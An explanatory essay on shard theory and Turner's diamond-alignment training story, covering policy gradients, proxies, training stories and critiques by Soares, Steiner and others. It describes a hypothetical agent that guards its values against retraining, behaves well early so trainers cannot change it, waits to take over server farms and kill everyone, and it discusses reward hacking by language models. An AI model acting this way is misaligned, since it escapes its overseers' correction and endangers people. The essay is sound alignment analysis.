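# Can shard-style training stories predict what an AI will come to value?

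## Background on reward, learned values and training stories

Shard theory is an account of how brains and artificial networks come to have values through learning. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, and one of Turner's examples shows what people dispute about it. A trainer gives an AI a reward whenever it comes near a diamond, and after enough rewards the AI reliably goes to diamonds. It may now care about diamonds, or it may equally care about shiny things, the sight of a diamond on its camera, finishing tasks, or the reward, since all of these went together during training. Turner thinks a trainer can use fairly ordinary methods to make real concern for diamonds likely. His critics doubt that anyone can predict what the AI will care about, or whether a concern for diamonds would last once the AI could examine and change itself.

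The founding texts, most of which date from 2021 and 2022, discuss imagined training runs. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) described a robot that learns mainly from reward, though he wrote that he thought language modelling was a more likely route to general AI. These texts are evidence of what the two sides argue, but they do not report on today's AI systems.

### Reinforcement learning and the policy gradient

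In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in some environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a situation into a probability for each available action. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and they depend on the network's parameters, which can number in the billions. Policy-gradient methods change the parameters so that actions followed by reward become more probable and actions followed by penalty less probable. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, uses this rule:

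Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and Δθ for the change in them, s is the situation, a is the action the agent took, πθ(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The term beginning with ∇θ, the gradient, is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the action's log-probability fastest. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one in the opposite direction. Widely used methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) average over a batch of actions, compare the reward with what the agent usually gets, and limit the size of each update.

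A simple example is a robot with a single parameter θ and two possible actions, approach and turn away. It approaches with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The gradient for approaching is 1 minus that probability, also 0.5. Suppose the robot approaches a diamond and receives a reward of 1. With α set to 1, θ goes from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of approaching next time rises to 0.62. If the robot then turns away and receives a reward of −1, θ rises to 1.12 and the probability of approaching rises to 0.75.

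The reward appears in this rule only as a multiplier on the update. The robot does not need to perceive or represent it. The rule also contains nothing about the trainer's reason for giving the reward. Suppose the robot has two parameters, both at zero, one that applies when a diamond is in view and one that applies when anything shiny is. A diamond is shiny, so a rewarded approach raises both by 0.5. The robot now approaches diamonds with probability 0.73 and bits of glass with probability 0.62. More training can teach the robot to distinguish diamonds from glass, provided the trainer shows it some glass.

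### Shards, concepts and proxies

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decision-making that are formed by reinforcement events and activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. In the summary's example, a person sees a friend smile and the brain's reward centre responds. Credit assignment, the process that traces a reward back to what produced it, then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

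The entry *Shard theory* on the forum LessWrong extends the definition to artificial networks. A shard is a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts, and reinforcement makes it more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. It can be as simple as "if a diamond is near, approach it". In a large network, shards can also be sophisticated enough that one may model several of them as bargaining with each other, which the entry offers as a possible explanation of why people act against their own better judgement. An agent of this kind has many values, each active in certain contexts, and may have no single goal that covers them all.

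A shard can respond to diamonds only if something in the network tracks them. That something is part of the world model, the concepts and predictive machinery with which the agent represents its surroundings. In Turner's scenario, the agent gets most of its world model from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, before it receives any reward. Turner relies on an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth to address whether the network's concept of a diamond would match the human one.

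Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposed that most physical systems allow short summaries of the information that matters at a distance, that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. Such concepts are called natural abstractions. For example, a gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and said that the tools to test it did not yet exist. A network that learns from human pictures and writing may also end up with human concepts simply because people made its data. Turner's scenario starts from such data, so it could work even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false.

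An agent can have a concept of something without caring about it, though. Many people know what diamonds are and have no interest in them. The target value is the value the trainers want the agent to have, which here is caring about real diamonds. A proxy is a feature that correlated with reward in training but is not the target. Turner lists "go to gems", "go to shiny objects" and "go to objects" among the proxies his trainers must guard against. While every gem in training is a diamond, an agent that wants gems behaves exactly as the trainers want. Its proxy becomes visible only in a new situation, where it may competently pursue the wrong thing. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

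### Reward and what the agent wants

For a long time, many researchers took the reward signal to be the obvious candidate for what an agent ends up wanting. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that care primarily about reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

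Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. At those moments the network is probably processing the trash, the can and the movements of its own arm, so the update builds up tendencies like "if trash is in view, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press it. Training has given it no motive that concerns the button, and a robot that cares about clearing trash can predict that pressing the button would make it clear less. Some people expect thoughts about reward to take hold early in training. Turner replies that one might as well expect a robot that works in a blue room to become devoted to blue walls.

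One objection is that training favours agents that want reward, because it keeps whatever earns high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness. Selection for reward, he adds, is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Another objection is based on theorems showing that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner thinks no real agent meets the conditions of these theorems, which include trying every action, because an agent that did so even once would soon destroy itself.

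The argument about red objects implies that there is no special reason to expect reward to become the agent's goal. The same argument applies to diamonds, though the essay does not take it that far. Turner expected an agent to come to optimize "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward", but he did not say which aspect.

Turner also made two corrections to the essay that matter for shard theory. He originally wrote that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that preceded the reward. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward gives more weight to certain actions in certain situations. In the example of the robot with two parameters, both parameters were zero and so contributed nothing to its first approach, but the update raised them anyway. The popular summary of shard theory, that reward strengthens whatever led to it, is therefore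 a simplification. In September 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a learned model of the environment. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist gwern had objected that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms.

The essay later faced a harder test when many language models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner classed nearly all of this as specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. An agent can do that without caring about the reward signal. He did give up his 2022 argument that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward and so cannot build a motive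 around it, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, but he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. A commenter on the post was less reassured, arguing that models like OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

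### Training stories

If reward does not determine what an agent wants, anyone who proposes to train a safe AI has to explain what does. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, suggested a format for such explanations in a 2021 post, "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?". As Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues restate it in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a training story consists of a training goal, which describes mechanistically what the trainers want the model to be doing, and a training rationale, which explains how and why training would produce a model that does it.

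*Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"* shows why the word "mechanistically" matters, using Hubinger's example of a program that sorts pictures of cats. High accuracy is not enough as a training goal, because very different programs could be accurate, including, at the extreme, an agent that values classifying cats for its own sake. So the goal specifies a program that uses the visual cues people use. This makes the training story falsifiable, and according to the notes it has partly failed, since image networks rely on cues that differ from human ones.

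Hubinger divides the rationale into constraints and nudges. Constraints are conditions that any trained model must meet, such as fitting the training data. Nudges are reasons to expect the intended model rather than another that meets the same constraints. If the intended model is an agent that wants diamonds, an agent that wants shiny things may also satisfy every constraint, and only the nudges would then give a reason to expect the first over the second.

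Hubinger judges a story by four questions:

- Training goal alignment: would every model that fits the goal be good for the world?
- Training goal competitiveness: would such a model be capable enough that rival systems do not make it obsolete?
- Training rationale alignment: would the training in fact produce a model that fits the goal?
- Training rationale competitiveness: is the training practicable, or does it need far more data or computing power than the alternatives?

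The training-story format is good at exposing gaps in a proposal. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)* (2022) applies it to a proposal to train AI in environments that reward cooperation. It finds that the proposal doesn't explain what would happen inside a robustly cooperative model, and relies only on the hope that cooperative behaviour in training will carry over.

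Many rationales appeal to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger considered this promising but risky. A rationale that rests only on inductive bias has to be right before training begins, because it gives trainers no way to check what the network is learning along the way. He also wanted training stories to include a sensitivity analysis, an estimate of how far the result would miss the goal if the rationale were slightly wrong.

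### Why diamonds

Turner wrote his diamond story in Hubinger's format, and the choice of diamonds removes one of the four questions. A story about an AI that cares for human welfare would first need a definition of human welfare, whereas diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. The entry *Diamond maximizer* describes an older open problem that also uses diamonds because it is physically clear what counts as one. Turner wants to know whether training can give an AI the value its trainers chose. He does not ask whether a world full of diamonds would be good, and in his story it is acceptable for the AI to kill everyone.

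That remains hard, because the AI can observe diamonds only through its sensors. Hubinger and colleagues retell an example from the researcher Paul Christiano and others in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens so that the picture stays the same. An AI that cares about the diamond would have had reason to stop the thief, but one that cares about the picture would not, because the picture hasn't changed. If the picture always matched what was in the vault during training, both AIs would have behaved alike and collected the same rewards.

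## The diamond story, step by step

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022), Turner set a modest training goal of an AI that makes many diamonds and protects its future production from rival AIs that do not care about them. His training rationale has three stages. The trainers get the AI to value diamonds while it is still simple, the value lasts until the AI understands itself well enough to protect that value, and the AI then takes over the world and makes diamonds. Turner does not list the premises behind each stage, but there are at least nine, numbered here where they arise.

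### From data about diamonds to a robot that walks

The AI starts as a large network that learns by predicting several kinds of data, with more diamonds in the data than usual. The trainers then add a memory that carries over from one moment to the next and an output that controls a robot body. The AI learns to move by imitation learning, copying the recorded actions of people in a simulation. In some of the recordings, people walk to diamonds because they want them. The trainers then move the AI from the simulation to a real robot.

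Turner has three reasons to expect the network to have a humanlike concept of diamond at this point. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and the second is the extra material about diamonds in the data. The third is that the people in the recordings act on their own concept of diamond, so the same concept helps the network predict their movements.

*Premise 1.* Before the network receives any reward, it has a concept of diamond similar to the human one, and this concept is active when a diamond is near.

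Imitation also gets the robot to approach diamonds. Policy-gradient training can reward only what the agent does, so a robot that never went near a diamond would never earn the reward.

*Premise 2.* The robot sometimes approaches diamonds before the trainers reward it for doing so.

### The first diamond shard

The trainers now reward the robot for going near diamonds. Turner expects the updates to produce something like "if a diamond is in view, move towards it", because the network already has a concept of diamonds and can walk, and a small change can connect the two. He cites the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of which behaviours a network learns fastest. In his reading, networks learn fastest what resembles things they have already learned. Charles Foster suggested that the trainers could also put a label reading "diamond" under the stone, so that the concept is more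 active when the reward arrives.

The trainers also penalise the robot for approaching other objects, to weaken proxies. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 trials. He wants them to happen early, before the robot knows anything about its training, because a robot that knew might approach the right objects just to stop the trainers from changing what it cares about.

The robot will form other habits too. If a trainer accidentally rewards it beside a wall, it may develop a weak tendency to turn around near walls. Turner accepts this because the diamond shard needs to be powerful but doesn't have to be the only shard.

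*Premise 3.* The early rewards connect approaching mainly to the diamond concept, and only weakly to proxies.

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, published a critique the same month, *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. In his reply, Turner agreed that getting the diamond shard to form properly is hard and called this a primary way he expects the story to go wrong, but he thought relatively simple interventions might well solve the problem.

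### Why no definition of diamond is needed

The older version of the problem starts from an exact definition. *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the value of a possible history of the universe depends on how long atoms spend in that state. The entry *ontology identification* poses the task for a program with unlimited computing power that must turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. If some other arrangement of matter satisfied the definition better than real diamond does, such a program would find it and make that instead.

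Turner's agent has a learned concept of diamonds instead of a definition. The more active the concept is, the more strongly the agent favours approaching. Suppose the concept's activity is 1 for a typical cut diamond, 0.6 for a dull industrial one and 0.1 for a piece of glass, and the shard multiplies this by 3 to get the θ of the one-parameter robot. The robot then approaches the three objects with probabilities of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.57. It favours the typical diamond most, without anyone having specified how pure a diamond must be. If the same shard still governs the agent when it is much more intelligent, Turner expects it to steer towards futures that contain typical diamonds. He adds that some people come to want diamonds without having a precise definition of them.

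A clever agent might look for an object that activates its diamond concept even more strongly than a diamond does. Turner answers with an example about friendship. Someone who values time with friends could look for whatever would make them feel most strongly that they were with friends, but they have no reason to, because they can predict that they would end up daydreaming. Similarly, an agent that judges plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce would reject a plan to fool itself. A commenter asked how searching for such tricks differs from thinking long and hard about what to do, since an agent that considered every possible plan would find them anyway. Turner (TurnTrout on the forum) called this a good question that he was trying to answer in later posts, though he was confident that the two are different.

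### Learning to plan and to want more

An agent that only walks to diamonds in view will not manufacture any. Turner expects it to learn to plan soon after the diamond shard forms, unless it already learned to in earlier training. The agent proposes a rough plan, predicts the consequences with its world model and adjusts the plan, while the diamond shard favours versions that lead to diamonds. Planning in this way is how the agent can later decide to take over server farms, although no trainer ever rewarded it for anything similar.

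It is less clear how a simple rule could turn into a standard for judging plans. The same commenter objected that shard theory begins with rules like "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but leaves out what happens in between. TurnTrout thought the gap was smaller than that but still substantial. He filled in part of it by quoting an account of a baby who already grabs any juice in sight. The baby happens to turn around, finds juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens both turning around and grabbing, and after many such events the baby turns around whenever it believes there is juice behind it. A reflex can thus come to depend on the baby's picture of the room. The example explains little about how shards would learn to negotiate.

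*Premise 4.* The rule about diamonds in view develops into a standard by which the agent judges plans.

An agent that plans might still be content with a few diamonds. Turner expects training to work against this, because the parts of the diamond shard that pursue diamonds more aggressively will reach them more often and earn more reward. In his story, the trainers also offer the agent lotteries. For example, they penalize it for choosing two diamonds for certain and reward it for choosing a 50% chance of five.

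The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so an agent that cares about the expected number will take it. Another agent might value a collection at the square root of its size, so that each extra diamond matters less than the last. It values the certain two diamonds at 1.41 and the gamble at 1.12, so it will take the two. The penalty and the reward remove this preference through training. Turner expects this change to hold at least in situations the agent represents similarly. He also thinks the lotteries may make the agent care somewhat more about reward itself.

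Wentworth raised another problem in the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*: almost none of the proposed training rewards the agent for creating diamonds. The agent might only want to be near many diamonds, or might even come to dislike distant ones. He suggested rewarding it directly for the amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner agreed that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he expected the desire to acquire diamonds to lead the agent to make them anyway. He said he would like to see Dyson swarms, fleets of solar collectors around a star, although nobody had ever rewarded him for building one. His example shows that people can want things they were never rewarded for, but it leaves open whether this agent would.

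*Premise 5.* The agent comes to want more diamonds to exist, and does not merely want to be near some.

### Mazes, chess and Lang's question

Soares objected that a robot trained only around diamonds would never learn to think. Turner's trainers therefore move on to increasingly hard tasks, such as chess and real mazes, and place a diamond at the end of each one. In his reply to *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner said that any task would do if it leaves room for great skill and has a clear end. He also suggested that the agent might come to outperform the people it had imitated. Simple statistical formulas often beat human experts, apparently because experts are good at spotting the relevant factors but bad at weighing them. Reward might likewise improve how the agent combines the skills it has copied. Turner admitted that this would take a great deal of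 training data.

Leon Lang, who wrote rough notes on the proposal, found it hardest to understand why the agent would still care about diamonds after thousands of hours of chess and mazes. Turner answers that the agent probably realises at the start of a maze that there is a diamond at the end, so the diamond shard influences its choices and the reward at the end strengthens that shard. A maze-solving shard may grow as well, but only maze rewards strengthen it, whereas every reward in the programme comes with a diamond.

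Lang put the worry into a formula for a simple agent with no memory or world model:

π(o) = softmax( Σᵢ aᵢ(o) · fᵢ(o) )

Here o is what the agent observes, and fᵢ(o) is shard i's list of bids, one number for each possible action. The number aᵢ(o), between 0 and 1, measures how active the shard is in that situation. The softmax function turns the total bids into probabilities, so the action with the highest total is the most likely.

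Suppose the agent stands at a fork in a maze. It can see a diamond to the left, behind a wall, but the way to it begins on the right. Only the diamond shard is active, with an activity of 1, and it bids 1 for left and 0 for right. The agent goes right with probability 0.27. Training could change the shard's bids to 0 for left and 2 for right, which raises the probability to 0.88. It could also switch the diamond shard off in mazes and create a maze shard with those same bids. The agent would behave the same way and collect the same rewards in both cases, but in the second, diamonds would play no part in its decision.

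If the agent happens to go right and receives a reward, the policy gradient update raises the diamond shard's bid for right but lowers the shard's activity, because the shard had bid for the wrong move. If the agent had known the route, its diamond shard would have bid 1 for right and 0 for left, and the same reward would have raised the shard's activity. Turner's answer therefore works to the extent that the agent knows where the diamond is and roughly how to get there.

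Lang suspected that a large, complicated diamond shard would be hard to extend, and that adding a new module unrelated to diamonds would often be simpler. If that happened often enough, the diamond shard could lose all its influence. Turner did not find this mechanism especially plausible, but he agreed that the shard could lose influence in some ways. He also did not think the shard had to be active in every situation. He argued that an agent that cares about games and diamonds will still make diamonds, and that people who take up an enjoyable new activity do not usually lose their other values. He called the question quantitative, but neither of them had numbers to answer it.

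They also disagreed about what keeps the concept of diamond in the network. Turner said reward does, by giving the concept credit for success. He expected gradient starvation to help, because once the diamond shard earns the reward, little training signal remains for stranger, more advanced concepts that might have replaced it. A commenter was not sure this would work, and Turner agreed that it might not. Lang thought the concept would survive simply because it helps the network predict the world. If he is right, the concept could last while the shard that uses it fades, and the agent would know about diamonds without caring about them.

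Another commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* noticed that the story depends heavily on the order of training, because what the agent learns early has to shape what it learns later. But a very large network changes only slightly with each update, which might make the order matter less. An update may also strengthen every computation that would have helped, instead of extending the one that already controls the agent's behavior. The commenter allowed that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect, but thought it too good to be true that ordinary training would have just the quirks that alignment needs. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true was not a reason for the story to fail, and that human learning may have the same helpful properties.

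*Premise 6.* As the agent learns harder tasks, the diamond shard keeps contributing to the choices that earn reward, so it remains the agent's strongest motivation.

### The agent studies itself

The agent keeps learning to predict what it will see next, which now depends on its own actions. To predict whether it will see the next room, it has to predict whether it will open the door. Turner illustrates this with a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. If he does not know this about himself and plans to walk past the bag on his way out, he will wrongly predict that he will leave without eating any. Because the agent has to predict its own actions, it learns which of its shards are active in which situations, and eventually how training changes them.

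Better self-knowledge is useful to almost any shard, so the agent begins to seek it. It monitors its own activations and reads about alignment theory. If the trainers have withheld such material, the agent finds a way to get it. What it learns may completely change its picture of itself. An agent that thought it was a robot may discover that it is a program running on many servers, and it is then unclear what being near a diamond would mean.

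*Premise 7.* The diamond shard keeps working when the agent's picture of itself and of the world changes.

Turner expects an agent that wants diamonds to guard against value drift, because it can predict that it would make fewer diamonds if it stopped wanting them. Meanwhile, training continues to strengthen its tendency to seek power. The agent has an alignment problem of its own, because further updates could weaken its concern for diamonds, new situations could give a different shard more influence, and one shard could try to rewrite the agent in its own favour.

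Turner thinks the agent is better placed to solve this problem than people are. It can read and edit its own parameters, keep backups and try out each change on an isolated copy. It can also set tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values begin to shift. By the time it can steal diamonds from its trainers, it knows that this would be unwise, so it waits until it can take over the world's server farms and kill everyone. With no rivals left, it has all the time it needs to improve itself carefully.

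*Premise 8.* The agent learns to understand and control changes to its values while diamonds are still its main concern.

### The values handshake

At this point, Turner's agent has many values:

| Shard | What it favours | When it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Acquiring as many as possible on average | In most situations |
| | Being near them | When the agent can easily bring some close |
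| | Seeing them | When some are nearby |
| | Producing them | When materials and technology are at hand |
| Power | More options and better chances of survival | In most situations |
| Reward | A high number where the reward signal used to be recorded | Where reward was once easy to get |
| Games | Playing | When a video game is nearby |
| | Winning | During a game |
| Human approval | Approval from people (weakly) | Near people, in settings like those of early training |

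The agent values power for its own sake because seeking power helped with many tasks in training. Turner expects its interest in reward to be weaker, since it learns what reward is only after the diamond shard has formed. It cares little about approval because few of its rewards depended on pleasing anyone.

These values sometimes conflict. The wish to see diamonds may lead the agent to look at a few nearby ones and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it acquired the 100 first, it could still look at the others afterwards, which would satisfy both parts of the diamond shard. The agent modifies itself to remove such conflicts until its shards share a single consistent set of values that applies in every situation. Turner calls this a values handshake. By then the acquiring part has the most influence, partly because of the lotteries, and the agent goes on to make a great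 many diamonds.

*Premise 9.* The diamond shard is strong enough in the handshake that the agent's final values still lead it to make many diamonds.

The final values may also include games and power. In December 2022 Turner added a note saying he was not trying to produce a diamond maximizer. He thinks it is extremely hard, and "anti-natural", to get an agent that ends up optimising one familiar quantity after it has reflected on its values. In his view, the equivalent for human purposes would be an AI that really helps people but also has other goals.

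### Disclaimers and open questions

Turner warned that he had made up many of the details and that many would be wrong even if the broad story worked. He offered a template that he expected to succeed for some sensible design choices, but he was not confident that events would follow this particular course. He also granted that other methods would probably reach superintelligence faster on the same budget. His main point was that if the story works at all, one of the field's simplest ideas, rewarding an agent when something good happens, was dismissed too quickly.

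A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* said that one could replace "approach diamond" with "satisfy humans" and tell the same story. Turner didn't expect that version to go well as written, even if the diamond version did, because he would want an AI to have a range of values that concern people. He thought such stories would be harder to tell, but still possible.

He left five questions open:

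1. Is shard theory broadly right?
2. How can trainers make sure that the concept of diamond forms?
3. How can they make sure that the diamond shard forms?
4. How can they get the diamond shard to generalise and to connect with the agent's model of itself, so that other shards do not remove it?
5. How can they prevent the agent's values from breaking down when its understanding of itself suddenly improves?

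Turner expects questions 2 and 3, which correspond to premises 1 and 3, to be the easiest to check. Both concern an early stage of training, long before the agent could deceive anyone, and researchers could look for the concept and the shard with interpretability tools, which examine what a network represents. They could start with today's smaller models if larger ones develop in much the same way early on. To support the idea that they do, Turner cites *Let's Agree to Agree*. *Let's Agree to Agree* found that image and text classifiers learn their examples in a similar order even when the networks differ in design. This evidence is indirect because learning to classify examples differs from learning from reward what to pursue, and the pattern disappeared on some artificial datasets.

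Turner thinks experiments are also the way to answer question 1. He thinks humans, the only known general intelligences, are evidence for shard theory, but an AI will not have the same inductive biases as a brain. Question 4 probably needs a better theory of how values form, though tests on smaller models may help. He expected more thought to resolve question 5, with help from answers to the other four. A commenter who went through the list with him thought questions 4 and 5 were the hard ones.

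## What the story predicts and what a guarantee would require

Arguments about the diamond story often turn on how much Turner is claiming. He could mean any of at least five things, listed here roughly in order of strength:

1. Some training run of this kind would produce an AI that makes many diamonds.
2. A sensible design, chosen in advance, would probably produce one.
3. If the trainers see certain signs early in training, the run will produce one.
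4. Every design within a stated range will produce one.
5. The outcome is assured.

Suppose trainers must choose among three curricula, three reward schemes, three sets of pre-training data and three robot bodies, giving 81 possible designs. "Some run would work" is true if even one of the 81 works, whether or not anyone could pick it out. "A sensible design would probably work" is true if most of the designs a careful trainer would choose work. To claim that a stated range works, someone has to name the designs, such as the 27 that use a particular curriculum, and all of them have to work. Trainers would need less of this knowledge if they had reliable early signs, because they could abandon bad runs without knowing beforehand which designs were good. To assure the outcome, they would also have to allow for accidents that no design controls.

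A predictive guarantee is a claim about a stated range of designs that someone can justify before training begins.

### What Turner commits himself to

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner claims that some run would work, presenting the story as one "which doesn't seem fundamentally blocked". He also claims that a sensible design would probably work, since he expects his template to succeed "for some foreseeably good design choices". "Foreseeably" implies that a trainer could recognise the good choices in advance, but Turner doesn't say how many there are or give a test for recognising them.

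In the comments, Turner distinguished the template from the particular story. Wentworth had argued that mistakes in the rewards would be fatal. Turner replied that, on Wentworth's assumptions, the particular story would probably fail even without such mistakes, but that he did not see why a bit more thought couldn't repair the template. His claim is hard to refute because a flaw in one design refutes only that design, which Turner can then change. He did invite a broader refutation by asking readers to link to any known flaw that was fatal and beyond repair.

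Turner's claims about early signs are weaker than the third one on the list. He writes that a simple diamond shard, once it exists, will probably keep growing as further rewards arrive. In his reply to *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he writes that if the diamond shard is strong at the time of the values handshake, the agent will probably settle on making lots of diamonds, all else being equal. The chess, the mazes and the agent's study of itself come between the shard's formation and the handshake, and Turner lists how to preserve the shard through all this among his open questions. A healthy diamond shard in the first week would therefore be a good sign, but trainers could not firmly predict from it what the agent would end up valuing.

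He thinks there are many ways to tell the story and that obvious tweaks would probably improve its chances, but he names no range of designs that would all work. He also told a commenter that, if the story works at all, rewarding an agent for good events can work in a "predictable-to-us way" that researchers can learn more about from current systems. He thus hopes that research will make a guarantee possible, but he does not offer one, and he disclaims any assured outcome.

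### Steiner's free parameters

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (January 2023) that stories like Turner's leave out choices that the result depends on. He discussed a version in which trainers reward an AI for doing good instead of for approaching diamonds. He called the unexplained steps "magic", meaning steps people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do.

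The curriculum is one such choice. If every training environment is simple, the agent can earn its rewards with rules of thumb that don't refer to people. If the environments become hard too quickly, training may fail, or the agent may learn rules that are better than nothing but not what the trainers wanted. A commenter asked why hard tasks would teach the wrong rules instead of none. Steiner gave the example of a beginner who learns chess only by playing Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, and gets a reward for each piece captured. The beginner never wins, so they can learn only how to capture pieces, which is a poor way to play chess. Steiner asked whether some intermediate difficulty would teach the agent roughly what the trainers intended, and how the trainers could know they had found it.

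When the target is goodness, the trainers must also decide what to reward. They might reward the AI for helping groups or for helping individuals, and if individuals, they must choose which ones. They also need to decide over what period the help should count, and whether to reward particular responses to ethical dilemmas or keep dilemmas rare in training. Steiner expects different decisions to produce different shards. He doesn't think the trainers must find the best set of decisions, but they do need one they have reason to trust. His last free parameter is when the agent becomes able to reflect on its values, which he thinks could happen too early or too late.

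Using diamonds as the target removes the question of whose good to reward, but the other choices remain. Turner gives an order of tasks but doesn't say how fast the difficulty should rise. He and Wentworth expected different results from rewarding the agent for being near diamonds. Turner writes that the agent may begin to reflect early, if the trainers have it predict some of its own later activity, or somewhat later otherwise.

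Another supporter of shard theory told Steiner that his objections were basically correct but not fatal. This commenter thought that almost any set of values friendly to people would stop an AI from killing everyone, and that trainers would easily find rewards that pointed in roughly the right direction. They could work out the details by trial and error, unless AI advanced too suddenly. This reply accepts a wider range of outcomes, so more designs would succeed. Turner does the same when he asks for a lot of diamonds rather than the most possible. But the commenter also worried that desirable shards might interact badly and make the agent behave in bizarre and harmful ways. Steiner asked why anyone should expect each shard to generalise well alone if shards can generalise so badly together.

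### Robust to which choices?

Turner replied that he had raised many of these questions himself, and that he saw no obvious reason to think good designs fall in a narrow zone with bad ones on either side. He also thought it quite plausible that shard theory needs little further work, because "value formation really is that easy / robust". Steiner asked how anyone would learn that value formation is that easy or robust.

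In response, Turner distinguished between a method that works and one that people know will work. The set-ups people would naturally try may produce good values even though nobody can justify believing so beforehand, just as someone may be holding the right key to a door before trying it in the lock. Turner therefore prefers to say that he doesn't know whether he knows how to solve alignment, rather than that he doesn't know how. He agreed that people would need more information to become highly confident.

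This reply defends the claims that some training run would work and that a sensible design would probably work, since both can be true without anyone knowing it. But it doesn't support a predictive guarantee, which by definition includes the justification for the prediction.

Steiner granted that he had been vague about the difference, but he did not think that simply going ahead would work. He argued that a method can only be robust to some range of changes. For shard theory to make alignment easy, the method has to tolerate the different ways people might make the choices they face, which depend on the concepts they use to describe the problem. With good concepts, the choices that matter are obvious and hard to get badly wrong. Steiner found it plausible that alignment would be easy for someone with a textbook from the future, but he doubted that such a textbook would be easy to get.

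The wrong concepts could mislead trainers. Suppose they vary the number of diamond trials from 50 to 1,000, get a robot that wants diamonds every time, and conclude that their method is robust. But the result depends on how strongly the robot represents diamonds relative to shininess when the reward arrives, and their laboratory happens to be dim. A second laboratory copies the method under bright lamps and gets a robot that wants shiny things. Neither laboratory tested the effect of lighting because nobody had listed it as a choice.

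Steiner expected trainers to make this kind of mistake with some of the choices, and he said this would reduce the chances of success exponentially. If there are ten choices that matter and trainers get each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, they get all ten right only 35% of the time. With twenty choices, they get them all right only 12% of the time. Turner can accept this arithmetic and still deny that so many choices matter. Neither he nor Steiner had experiments that could settle how many do.

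### The original diamond-maximizer problem

Steiner asked whether trainers could choose the right settings. Soares objected that even a successful run would solve the wrong problem. The original problem is to specify a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. This is extremely hard even with an exact goal and unlimited computing power, so *Diamond maximizer* concludes that the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason alignment is difficult.

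Several difficulties remain because the computer is a physical object in the world it acts on. The program must not wreck its own hardware by mistake. If it rewrites itself or builds other programs to help, the new programs must still pursue diamonds. It must also work under whatever laws of physics turn out to be true, and recognise carbon atoms in whatever theory it arrives at. It may meet other agents that can predict what it will do. The entry also describes an easier version in which the program runs outside the world and no other agent predicts it. The main remaining difficulty is then probably identifying diamonds in an unfamiliar theory of physics, and the entry calls even this version unsolved.

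Soares argues in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that Turner replaced the diamond maximizer problem with an easier one. The original problem calls for an AI that definitely optimises one simple thing. An AI that makes a little diamond doesn't solve it, and neither does one that probably makes a decent amount while spending much of its resources on other things, although Soares would count the second as more progress. He cares about the problem because people who could build such an optimiser, even in an idealised model, would have learned something important about how to point cognition at any target. In his view, Turner proposes to train an AI around diamonds and hope that it still cares about them to some extent afterwards. Soares doubts that it would, and thinks that even a partial success would teach researchers none of what they need to know.

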